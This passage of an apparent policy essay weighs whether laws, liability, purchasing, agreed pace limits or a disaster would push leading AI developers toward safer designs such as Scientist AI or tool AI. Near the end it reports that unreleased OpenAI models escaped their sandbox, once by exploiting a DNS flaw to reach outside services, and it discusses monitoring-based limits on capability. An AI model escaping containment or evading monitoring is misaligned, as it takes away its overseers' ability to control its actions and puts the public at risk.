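None of the three American state laws on leading AI developers changes the inequality much, because a developer can comply with them whatever design it uses. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

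The penalties are also small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, an amount Anthropic earns in about six and a half minutes. The laws may still raise L indirectly, because an injured person's lawyers can compare what the company did with its published framework and auditor's report.

Amodei's proposals for federal law would go further but would not prescribe a design either. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he wanted mandatory tests for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A developer that has to pass a test will look for the cheapest way to do so, usually an add-on protection. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act likewise lets manufacturers meet its requirements without CHERI.

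A law could also require a particular design, which would largely remove D among the companies it covered because they would all have to rebuild at the same time. But legislators would have to know which design works, and nobody has yet built the full Scientist AI or the general gatekeeper. Even the CHERI standard for RISC-V missed its target date. A requirement for one narrow use, such as machine-checked proofs for software that controls a power grid, would be far easier to write and enforce.

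L depends partly on liability. Amodei, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wants AI companies to pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed safety laws. Courts would have to decide what counts as reasonable care, and they often look at what other companies do. Until some company adopts a redesign, a developer can argue that ordinary precautions were enough. Once one company shows that a safer design is practical, that argument weakens for the others, so a single adopter could raise L across the industry. Strict liability, which Aguirre proposes for the most dangerous systems, wouldn't need a first adopter. Mowshowitz and Amodei agree that liability can't ensure safety by itself.

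Government purchasing works through B, but the sums are probably too small to influence a leading developer. If buyers who insist on a guarantee provided 5% of Anthropic's revenue and paid 20% extra for it, the company would earn about $0.8 billion more a year. It would then need ten years to recover even the lower estimate of what a pause would cost. The same amount would transform a specialised supplier's business. Purchasing rules can therefore help create a market for narrow systems, but they are unlikely to change how the largest companies train their main models.

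### Agreed limits on the pace

If every developer slowed down, one that rebuilt its system would fall less far behind its competitors. Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help improve the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait.

Suppose a company brings out a new generation every six months and the wait delays the next one by its full length. A 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to about nine months:

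14 × 6/9 ≈ 9.3 points a year.

A developer that spent a year rebuilding would then lose 9.3 points instead of 14, or 10.5 with a 60-day wait. These reductions are upper bounds, because companies could keep using older models for research while they waited. Until rivals also wait, Anthropic's own 14-day wait has the opposite effect and could set the company back by up to one point a year.

Such a law would do little about developers outside its reach. If the leading American companies slowed to 9.3 points a year while open-weight models continued at 14, the open-weight models would catch up in about nine months. Open-weight developers may partly depend on the leaders for ideas and training data, in which case their progress would slow too. But a developer that planned to rebuild while an agreement protected it would have to count on that slowdown.

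In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people's abilities, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. This could have a larger effect. While a limit held, rivals could not move past it, so a developer that had reached it could rebuild its system without losing much ground. If the new design made it easier to prove that the safeguards were adequate, rebuilding might even be the quickest way past the limit. D would then be negative, and the redesign would help the company compete.

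That depends on details that don't exist yet. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what the penalty would be. It does suggest basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do, which developers could try to satisfy by improving their monitoring instead of their designs. The suggested measure, how well a model predicts text, would restrict an accurate predictor without goals about as much as an agent, so it would give Scientist AI no advantage. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that getting all the leading developers to agree will be difficult.

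### A disaster or a better product

Two events could overturn the forecast about leading developers. One is a disaster serious enough to change companies' and governments' estimates of the risk. L would rise sharply, frightened buyers would raise B, and a government might order every company to stop, which would eliminate D.

Smaller incidents have not had this effect. OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). The 11-day pause came in September, after experimental models escaped by using a flaw in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to reach outside services. OpenAI then resumed training with tighter security and no internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*,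 2026). The company stopped twice within two months, which is more than many people would have predicted, but both times it resumed the same basic method with added protections.

Computing's record is a poor guide to what would follow a larger disaster. Memory errors have done enormous damage over several decades, but the damage was spread across many attacks and victims, and no single attack forced the industry to change its processors. An AI disaster could harm a great many people at once, and governments would then have to choose from whatever was ready. They could order companies to disconnect general models from their tools within days, so tool AI is the most likely of the three proposals to be adopted after a disaster. Scientist AI and the gatekeeper would be realistic choices only if somebody had already built and tested them, which is a good reason to fund prototypes that no company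 wants to buy yet.

The other event is a redesign that performs better than what it replaces. R would then be negative, and developers could add safety without giving up performance. This happened with Firefox's verified encryption code and Android's move to Rust. A predictor that gave well-calibrated probabilities might likewise sell well to scientists, insurers and banks, who lose money when a model assigns high probability to a wrong answer.

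Epoch AI's scores show that a new training method can raise capability as much as a year of ordinary progress. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 129 in November 2024, and its reasoning model o1 scored 143 a month later. Rivals followed without a law or an agreement. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a reasoning model in January 2025 that scored nearly seven points more than the ordinary model it had released 25 days earlier. A safer design with a similar advantage would probably spread just as fast. But those gains came with more reinforcement learning, and Scientist AI would have to match them with much less of it.
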